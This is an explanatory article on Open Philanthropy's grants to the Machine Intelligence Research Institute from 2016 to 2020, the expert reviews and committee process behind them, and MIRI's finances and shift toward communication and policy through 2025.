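# Open Philanthropy's last grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the institute's turn to communication and policy

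## Who are Open Philanthropy and MIRI, and why did one fund the other?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger posed by AI systems smarter than people. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was for years the largest funder of work on AI safety. It recommended several grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020. The last was also the largest, at $7.7 million over two years. In December 2020, MIRI declared its main research push a failure, and its first priority is now to persuade governments to halt the development of the most capable AI. Whether the end of the grants is connected to MIRI's change of direction depends partly on what Open Philanthropy believed it was funding, and the evidence on that begins with the first grant.

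### The institute and the funder

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, together with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky then began to worry that very capable systems could be dangerous. For several years, by Open Philanthropy's account, the institute mostly wrote about AI safety for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit, a conference. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work. It had little to do with mainstream academia but was part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

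Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organization in June 2017.

This arrangement explains why Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants. Its staff looked into a possible recipient, settled on an amount and published their reasons, and Good Ventures paid. Good Ventures lists the 2017 grant to MIRI on its website as one that Open Philanthropy recommended. A gift that Moskovitz or Tuna makes directly reflects the donor's own judgement and need not reflect the opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff.

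In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its director of communications wrote that the organization had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Many outsiders thought the two were the same, which was one reason for the new name. By then it also had other clients, and it reported over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion since the beginning.

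MIRI and its future funder had been arguing for years before the first grant. Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, published a critique of the institute in 2012, and public exchanges about its strategy followed in 2013 and 2014, as MIRI (2016) recalled when it announced the grant. Open Philanthropy also said its early conversations with MIRI helped it decide to investigate the risks of advanced AI, which it eventually made one of its focus areas.

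### Alignment research and agent foundations

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. MIRI's main contribution before 2020 was agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and modify itself. The argument for this research was roughly that designers need a satisfying account of how a highly capable AI system ought to reason before they build one. Without that account they would make mistakes, and because people may be unable to correct a system once it is capable enough, even a seemingly small mistake could be catastrophic.

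Much of the work used formal logic. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) that logic was the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that lacks the time to work everything out. He did not expect future AI to consist of theorem provers, though the use of logic had led some readers to suppose that MIRI did.

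Logical induction is the best-known example. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about missing information, but it has no good way to handle uncertainty about the results of computations nobody has done. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrated the gap with the decimal digit of pi at position 10^100. Nobody knows whether that digit is a 7, and a sensible person would put the probability at about one in ten, but the traditional theory allows only zero or one because the definition of pi already fixes the answer.

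In September 2016 MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction* (2016), which contains an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) has the plainest explanation of the underlying idea, which comes from stock trading. Each statement corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability is the share's price, so at 50 percent anyone may buy the share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 50 cents. The reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if, very roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The traders are strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning that the running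 time grows only moderately as the problem gets bigger.

To see why this rule produces sensible guesses, suppose the reasoner priced every share of the type "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell such shares indefinitely, keeping 30 cents on about nine in ten and losing 70 cents on the tenth, for an average gain of 20 cents a share. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices have to move towards 10 cents. For the same reason, it must learn other patterns in which statements turn out true, often long before anyone could prove the statements one by one. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares called the algorithm computable but inefficient. It was theoretical work, and nobody at MIRI offered it as a tool for engineers.

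### The first grant and the review behind it

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for one year, in August 2016, shortly before that paper. It did so despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and it published an unusually long explanation because other donors had also found the institute hard to judge. Few people outside MIRI had the background to assess the work, so Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and had other people read them.

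Four members of the panel were AI researchers who served as Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. The other eight were anonymous outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student.

| Work | Subject | Who judged it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
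| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | A theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs | Two advisers, one outside reviewer | Technically impressive; advisers doubted that AI safety would need it |
| Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Approximate answers to questions too costly to compute | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relations between statements | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
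| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Probabilities that respect observed patterns | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Both properties at once | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer | Open Philanthropy held off until it could read the paper |

The theorem-prover paper got the most favorable reviews. Gödel's theorems show that a rich, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to be a problem for a program that must check an upgraded version of itself before installing it. Fallenstein and Kumar built a working solution in which one program can check a second that checks a third, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project.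 The two advisers were also impressed, but they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and learned habits, where this obstacle would rarely arise. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it lower.

"Inductive Coherence" fared worse. One professor noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and suspected that a user who stopped it early could never find out how close its current estimate was to the final one. An adviser raised the related safety concern that the paper's guarantees are about what a system will eventually believe, so a system could satisfy them all and still be certain of something unproved when it had to act.

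Soares conceded much of this, and said that neither that paper nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in the conflict between the simple method for respecting logic and the simple method for learning patterns, and trying to reconcile them had produced logical induction. Soares thought the real disagreement was over MIRI's beliefs that it would be very hard to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI arrives first. The advisers were less persuaded of both, and reading papers about theorem provers would not settle the disagreement.

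Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could help make AI safer, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day. Their impression was that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. They agreed most strongly that the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The advisers compared all the work they reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

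That verdict is harsh, and the review behind it was limited. The result that MIRI valued most got no outside review, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored work by newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this prediction, which weakens the verdict but also the case for funding, since a funder has very little evidence to rely on if experts cannot recognize good work when they read it.

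### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy's first reason for funding MIRI was that it doubted its own assessment of the research. MIRI had worked on the problem when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, the money could matter a great deal, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

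Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, and Open Philanthropy thought it had done much to publicize and clarify the problem. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organizations get started. It was drawing technical people into the field, and Open Philanthropy saw value in having some of them look for ways the standard approaches could go wrong. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had put into the review.

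Open Philanthropy also had reservations about MIRI's research and how it communicated. It believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or wary of being associated with it.

Open Philanthropy thought any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, the upper figure being the amount that would have let MIRI hire as fast as it could. It chose $500,000, partly because that sum best signalled its attitude toward the institute, which had a budget of about $2 million. It was likely to renew the grant after a year, but expected to stop after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

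MIRI told its supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the reviews were "generally negative". Soares found most of the criticism reasonable. In October 2016, during MIRI's annual fundraiser, a critic who had complained about the institute's thin record since 2012 argued that the write-up was worse for MIRI than one of its staff had suggested. The critic thought that if Dewey could not see the value of the work after 100 hours, the most likely explanation was that the work was not very good. Carl Shulman, another member of the effective altruism community, disagreed, and the two bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable, with the money to go to the winner's choice of charity.

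### The 2017 renewal

Dewey still had doubts of his own in 2017, before the renewal. He gave about a 20 percent chance that research of the kind under review would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity while little other alignment work went on. Allowing for the other work, he put the chance at about 10 percent. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair a real one. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, since a system that learned human judgement only imperfectly might still know enough to check with its users. Soares answered that theory tends to help less directly, by showing engineers which tools fit a problem, as Bayesian probability has done in machine learning. Dewey thought a 10 percent chance was enough to justify funding some of this research,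 which few others would support, but he was ambivalent about funding MIRI to do more of it.

A few months later Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support. The increase came sooner than it had planned and had two main causes. One was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of the work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. It now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

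Open Philanthropy added that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, and that it would not normally make a grant of this size based on one such review. The review was most useful for judging technical quality, which Open Philanthropy had admitted it had trouble doing. It did much less to answer the advisers' other objection, that the topic itself was unpromising for AI safety.

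The second cause was the growth in Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants, which was unrelated to MIRI's work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would have suggested that it thought MIRI's approach was the right one. By late 2017 it had recommended several more, so it worried less about giving that impression.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) noted that the funder usually avoided paying more than half of any organization's costs, because a grantee that depends on one source is fragile and may lose its independence. There was already some reason to worry about support from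 other donors. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, the first after Open Philanthropy's support began, ended about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, though later gifts made up the difference. During the fundraiser, Soares had wondered whether donors were leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy or taking its earlier, cautious grant as a hint to hold back.

Shulman won the bet and had the $1,000 sent to MIRI. The loser concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. The larger grant made that a reasonable conclusion, though it was perhaps too favorable to MIRI given the reasons for the grant.

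A small grant of $150,000 followed, listed in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry for June 2018. It was for a retraining project, which was to pay programmers and other technical people while they prepared to move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI expected each person to need three to six months to prepare.

This brought the total to $4.4 million before further grants in 2019 and 2020. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by MIRI's research when it committed the money. It funded MIRI because it saw a small chance that the research would succeed and because MIRI was useful to a young field in other ways. Its first write-up had warned that continued support would depend on a better case for the research.

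## What were the last grants, and when did they run out?

Until 2019, Open Philanthropy's staff investigated MIRI and recommended the size of its grants. A committee voted on the size of the 2019 grant and the much larger 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy published almost no reasons for either amount. The 2020 grant covered two years, so the support ended at the end of 2021. Neither organization's records contain a later grant for MIRI's own work, although money for another project continued to pass through MIRI's accounts and can be mistaken for such a grant.

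### The 2019 grant

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year general support grant in February 2019, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. The grant was $2,112,500 when MIRI (2019) announced it that April. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 in November, bringing the total to $2,652,500, the amount listed in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. MIRI planned to use the money for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

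The new grant overlapped with the three-year grant from 2017, which had a final payment of $1.25 million due. With that payment and half of the new grant, MIRI expected about $2.31 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019, up from $1.4 million in 2018. Without another award, it would have received only the other half of the new grant, about $1.06 million, in 2020 and nothing after that.

### How the committee set the sums

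The Committee for Effective Altruism Support was a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. It decided on grants to several of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism community, and MIRI's 2019 grant came out of its first round. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read materials submitted by the grantees, then met to discuss the organizations, including how much more money each could put to good use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later giving. Open Philanthropy granted each organization the average of the members' figures.

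Suppose three members wanted to give MIRI $2 million, $5 million and $11 million. MIRI would get the average, $6 million, so the member who favored $11 million would have raised the grant above what the other two thought right. Open Philanthropy preferred averaging to a majority vote or a consensus because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. It described its giving as "hits-based", meaning that it accepted many disappointing grants for the sake of a few very successful ones. A committee that needed consensus would probably have made fewer unusual bets.

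This makes it hard to tell from the two grants what the committee thought of MIRI. Members could support it for different reasons without having to reconcile them in a single argument. MIRI's share also depended on the size of the budget and on how the other grantees compared, so a larger grant might mean that members had a higher opinion of MIRI than before, or only that they had more money to divide. Open Philanthropy's accounts of the committee and the two grants include neither the budget nor the individual votes.

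Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment. It needed one because, as its grantees grew, it had struggled to decide how much to give each one and to understand their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to hold them to account, even though it was providing so much of their funding. It hoped that involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic. It admitted that it was still doing less oversight and vetting than it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to believe it had investigated these organizations more deeply than it had.

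MIRI's donors had particular reason to notice that admission. Anyone who took a cue from the much larger 2020 grant could easily have assumed that Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI as thoroughly as it had in 2016, but the procedure it described was much lighter.

### The 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy awarded its last grant to MIRI in February 2020. It was worth $7,703,750 over two years, almost three times the 2019 grant. MIRI announced it in April as its largest to date.

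Open Philanthropy's published explanation is four sentences long. The first three cover the amount, the purpose and the previous grant. In the fourth, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in past write-ups, but that the committee's combined judgement had determined the amount. The page for the 2019 grant contains the same statement. Committee members reviewed both texts but did not write them, and MIRI's staff also saw them before publication. The reasoning itself appears only in what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 and 2017.

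If the pros and cons were about the same, it is odd that the sum rose so much. MIRI's own arithmetic goes some way towards explaining it. MIRI added the new grant to the money still to come from 2019 and spread the total over two years:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New grant | $7,703,750 |
| Second half of the original 2019 grant | $1,056,250 |
| Total for 2020 and 2021 | $8,760,000 |
| Per year | $4,380,000 |

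The $540,000 from November 2019 is not in this calculation, presumably because Open Philanthropy had already paid it.

MIRI estimated that $4.38 million a year would cover roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had set out to pay half of a budget of about $2.5 million a year, or $1.25 million. Half of the larger budget would have been about $3.65 million a year, so budget growth accounts for about three quarters of the increase between the 2017 and 2020 grants. The rise from half to 60 percent accounts for the rest.

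The comparison is rough, since MIRI rounded its percentage and the 2017 figure was a conservative estimate. Still, it suggests that the record grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more enthusiastic about MIRI's research. MIRI had grown and planned to keep growing, and Open Philanthropy was paying a somewhat larger share of the cost.

The grant also made MIRI more dependent on one funder. MIRI announced two other grants alongside it: $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had given it $600,000 the year before, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement. MIRI had expected another $600,000 from the Berkeley charity, so it lowered its estimate of its reserves by $300,000. Even so, it wrote that the new grants had put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

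### Ben Delo's missing share

The sum in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* is $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure for the same grant. The difference was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX.

The arrangement was new when the committee made its decision. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, had announced that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to give away. The money was for "long-termist" grants, which Open Philanthropy judged by their effect on the long-term future of civilization, including grants for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy then told a few grantees, including MIRI, that Delo was paying for part of their grants.

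Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership with Delo after legal charges against him. Karnofsky's post now opens with a note saying that Open Philanthropy never received any money from Delo and that Moskovitz and Tuna provided all the funds for the grants in question. MIRI also updated its announcement to say that other funders had stepped in and that the size of its grant was unchanged. Those funders were therefore Moskovitz and Tuna, who were already paying for the rest.

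Good Ventures' entry for the 2020 grant still has the lower amount. For the 2019 grant, which Delo had no part in, it lists the full $2,652,500. Most likely, nobody revised the 2020 entry after the partnership collapsed, though the couple could also have paid the remainder by another route. In either case, adding up MIRI's grants from Good Ventures' website gives a total that is $1.46 million too low.

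The planned split may also explain why Open Philanthropy's share of the budget rose to 60 percent. Good Ventures' $6,243,750, plus the money still to come from 2019, comes to $7.3 million over two years, or $3.65 million a year. That is 50 percent of MIRI's predicted budget, the most Open Philanthropy would usually fund. Delo's contribution would have supplied the other 10 percent. Open Philanthropy did not describe its reasoning this way, and the match could be a coincidence. If it was deliberate, the collapse of the partnership left Moskovitz and Tuna paying a larger share than they had intended.

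### The total

Over four years, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants to MIRI, totaling $14.6 million. The last grant made up more than half of that.

| Awarded | Amount | Length | Who settled the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee |
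| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

The $150,000 grant for the retraining project in 2018 brings the figure to $14,756,250. Other counts agree. An article on MIRI on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, put Open Philanthropy's support at over $14.7 million as of July 2022. MIRI's list of its largest donors, *Top Contributors*, gave a total of $14,758,050 for Open Philanthropy in its 13 November 2021 version, which is $1,800 more than the sum of the grants.

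### When the support ended

In the November 2021 list, MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with the whole of the last grant, so the grant had probably been paid in full by then. This fits MIRI's announcement, which had assigned the money to its 2020 and 2021 budgets. Because general support comes with few conditions, MIRI could have saved some of the money and spent it later, but it had no further payments to expect from Open Philanthropy after the end of 2021.

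The obvious time for a renewal was early 2022, since the 2019 and 2020 awards had both come in February. The committee was still active a year earlier. It recommended $7.5 million for one of the movement's central organizations in February 2021, when MIRI still had most of a year of funding left, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)*.

Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, two years after MIRI's last award. Two teams took over its work, one responsible for building the field of people working on global catastrophic risks and the other for effective altruism projects in global health and wellbeing. MIRI had told its supporters in 2019 that Open Philanthropy planned to use the committee to decide the size of any future grants, so the closure ended the process through which MIRI had received its last two. The closure alone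 can't explain the lack of a renewal, because the new teams could have recommended a grant to MIRI.

### Later money that was not for MIRI

Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 grant lists related awards, newest first. In 2025, the newest one listed was still the February 2020 grant.

MIRI's audited accounts are stronger evidence because they cover grants from every source. MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report for 2023* (2024) lists $936,227 in grants received in 2022 and $922,000 in 2023. Its *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* lists $422,338 for 2024 and $818,454 for 2025. Open Philanthropy alone had been providing $4.38 million a year, so a renewal near that size would be easy to see in these totals.

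A smaller award would be harder to spot, and MIRI's list of donors seems at first to contain one. The 30 April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* still lists Open Philanthropy first among "recent" supporters, and its total has risen to $15,925,143. That is $1,167,093 more than in November 2021, when MIRI had already counted all of the last grant.

Nearly all of this increase can be traced to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI and the strategic questions it raises. AI Impacts did its work at MIRI and asked donors to make their cheques out to MIRI, with "For AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI would know where to direct the money. Open Philanthropy gave the project five general support grants:

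| Year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $32,000 |
| 2018 | $100,000 |
| 2020 | $50,000 |
| 2022 | $364,893 |
| 2023 | $620,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,166,893** |

The total is $200 short of the increase in MIRI's list. MIRI evidently left these grants out of Open Philanthropy's total in 2021 and included them later, though the earliest dates from 2016. A separate $345,000 grant for a survey of AI experts, also in Open Philanthropy's database, does not seem to be part of MIRI's count.

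The 2020 grant to AI Impacts is the easiest to mistake for support for MIRI. Open Philanthropy recommended it in November of that year, nine months after MIRI's last general support grant, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* says the $50,000 went "via" MIRI. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2018)* uses similar wording. The larger grants, one in June 2022 and a two-year grant in 2023, came after MIRI's own support had ended. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*, which covers the June 2022 grant, and its page for the 2023 grant both list AI Impacts alone as the recipient.

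MIRI could not use this money for its own research. Its accountants classed the AI Impacts balance as restricted by donors to a particular purpose or period. Of the $922,000 in grants that MIRI received in 2023, only $1,000 was unrestricted. Changes in the restricted balances that year suggest that the other $921,000, from Open Philanthropy and other funders, was all for AI Impacts. MIRI still held $416,870 for the project at the end of 2023, but just $2,399 by the end of 2025.

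The increase in the donor list cannot include the $10 million from Moskovitz that MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI credited that gift to Moskovitz by name and did not add it to Open Philanthropy's total.

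## What did MIRI live on after the grants?

MIRI was not short of money when Open Philanthropy's grants ended. In May 2021, about seven months before that support ran out, MIRI announced two cryptocurrency gifts worth almost $20 million in total, as much as Open Philanthropy would have given in about four and a half years at the rate of its last grants. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI raised little and lived mostly on its savings. It held no fundraiser until late 2025.

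### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had already given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the investor gave 3,001 MKR. These tokens are used to govern MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The donor let it spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

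Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the smaller gift on 12 May 2021, the day before the announcement. It was 1,050 ETH, Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159. The gift surprised MIRI, and in the announcement MIRI mentioned no limit on when it could spend the money.

The $15.6 million came from the anonymous investor, not from Buterin, whose gift MIRI announced at the same time. MIRI called Buterin's gift the third-largest contribution to its research up to then, after the anonymous one and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* put Buterin's gift to MIRI at about $4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the three as its largest donors, in the same order.

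The anonymous donor's $2.5 million a year replaced a little over half of the $4.38 million a year MIRI had been getting from Open Philanthropy. Buterin's gift and older savings could cover the rest. Grants from other institutions were much too small to do so. According to the EA Forum's article on MIRI, by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given MIRI nearly $900,000 in all, and Effective Altruism Funds had given just over $670,000. Together, these grants came to about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's total.

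### The accounts from 2019 to 2024

American charities report their finances to the tax authorities each year on Form 990. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects MIRI's filings. The latest filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), covers 2024. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, and the last column shows net assets divided by the same year's expenses.

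| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 2.3 |

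Revenue more than tripled in 2021 because MIRI recorded the entire anonymous gift when it arrived, including the money it could not spend until later. Spending did not rise to match, partly because of the donor's yearly limit and partly because MIRI was scaling back its research. Without the two cryptocurrency gifts, revenue that year would have been about $5.6 million, less than MIRI spent, even though Open Philanthropy was still funding it.

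The audited accounts show the anonymous gift running down on schedule. MIRI had $11.1 million in time-restricted money at the end of 2022. The balance fell by exactly $2.5 million in each of the next two years, to $8.6 million at the end of 2023 and $6.1 million at the end of 2024 (MIRI's *Financial Statements*, 2025). By the end of 2025 it was zero.

Each of these balances is $492,468 higher than the announcement implies, probably because MIRI recorded the tokens at their value on arrival, about $16.1 million, and then sold them for less. It reported a loss of almost the same amount, $495,133, on sales of assets in 2021.

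The same accounting makes the later years look worse than they were. MIRI ran a deficit of about $5 million in both 2023 and 2024, but half of each deficit was covered by money the donor had set aside for that year, which MIRI had already counted as revenue in 2021.

MIRI's net assets fell by $5.9 million in 2022, though its deficit was only $3.4 million. Most of the difference was a $2.4 million paper loss on investments. Form 990 revenue excludes changes in the value of investments that an organization still holds, so the deficit didn't include this loss. The investments later recovered, and from 2022 to 2024 MIRI made a net gain of about $0.8 million on its investments.

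MIRI received about $280,000 in new donations in 2023 and $286,000 in 2024, not counting grants for AI Impacts and some donated office space. Its investments earned roughly five times as much in each year. Each year's donations would have covered less than three weeks of MIRI's spending.

### How long the money would have lasted

MIRI aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve. At the end of December 2020, the month it declared its main research push a failure, it had enough for about 15 months. This figure understates its position somewhat, because part of Open Philanthropy's last grant was probably still to come. MIRI recorded $7.63 million in contributions from all donors in 2020, slightly less than that grant alone, so it can't have recorded the full grant that year.

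When the grant ended a year later, the reserves were enough for 4.4 years at the 2021 rate of spending, or 5.6 years at the lower 2022 rate.

About $13.6 million of the $29.6 million was still under the anonymous donor's time limit, which left roughly $16 million available. If MIRI had kept spending $7.7 million a year, its record from 2020, with no new income and no investment gains or losses, it would have needed $23.1 million for 2022 to 2024. The $16 million and three yearly releases of $2.5 million come to $23.5 million, so the limit would not have forced it to cut back in those years. Its total savings would have lasted until late 2025.

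MIRI says its turn to communication and governance research began in 2023. It started that year with enough reserves for 4.5 years at its 2022 rate of spending, or 3.5 years at its 2023 rate. By the end of 2023, shortly before it published its new strategy, it had enough for 2.9 years. Its reserves were therefore still above its target when it changed course.

MIRI's net assets at the end of 2023 were $19.7 million, slightly less than the $20 million that the two donors had given. If it had spent as much without those gifts and hadn't replaced them, it would have run out of savings at about the time it was changing strategy, though it would surely have held a fundraiser or made deeper cuts first.

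They also left MIRI free to change what it worked on. The auditors classed the anonymous gift as restricted by time but not by purpose, so MIRI could spend it on communication as freely as on mathematics.

### Where the spending went

MIRI's spending did not follow its income in these years. It fell in 2021, when revenue was the highest in MIRI's history, and again in 2022. In 2023 it rose by more than $1.5 million, although revenue fell slightly. This suggests that a shortage of money was not driving MIRI's decisions. If it had been, spending should have risen after the gifts and stayed low once little new income was coming in.

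MIRI's spending rose in 2023 for several reasons. It spent nearly twice as much on contractors as in 2022, and its grants to other organizations and people went from $10,000 to $318,000. Salaries rose by about $0.6 million, and more than half of that came from the rise in Yudkowsky's reported pay from $188,233 to $573,477. About $1 million of the year's spending was AI Impacts money.

The change of strategy is also visible in the audited accounts, which divide spending on programmes between research and outreach:

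| Year | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,579,503 | $193,521 |
| 2023 | $5,098,504 | $948,460 |
| 2024 | $3,249,353 | $1,758,514 |
| 2025 | $1,759,293 | $3,804,017 |

MIRI spent almost 20 times as much on outreach in 2025 as in 2022. It paid for most of the increase by spending less on research, and the combined total for the two columns was lower in 2025 than in 2023. The research column is a poor measure of alignment research because it includes AI Impacts and most of MIRI's newer work on governance.

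### The reserves in 2024 and 2025

In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had intended to hold a fundraiser in 2024, its first since 2019, but called it off because it had just over two years of reserves. It said it had not needed to raise money "in some time" because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. That support included Open Philanthropy's last grant and the cryptocurrency. MIRI reported that its yearly expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, and the tax filings confirm these figures.

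In the update, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with reserves of $16 million. The accounts show spending of $6.5 million and net assets of $15.2 million. MIRI may have left AI Impacts out of its projection, but that project used about $0.56 million in 2024, which would explain only part of the difference in spending.

A year later, MIRI's reserves were too small for its plans. MIRI (2025) expected to finish 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more. That would cover 15 months at its median 2026 budget of $8 million, and was $6 million short of its target of two years' reserves. MIRI then held its first fundraiser in six years.

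MIRI ended 2025 in a better financial position than that. It spent $7.7 million, more than the $7.1 million it had forecast, but still had net assets of $12.4 million on 31 December. Donations and grants had recovered to $2.3 million, and it made another $1.8 million on its investments.

### Would MIRI have grown with more money?

The accounts make it unlikely that a lack of money forced the cuts of 2021 and 2022, but they cannot show what MIRI would have done with a renewed grant on top of its savings.

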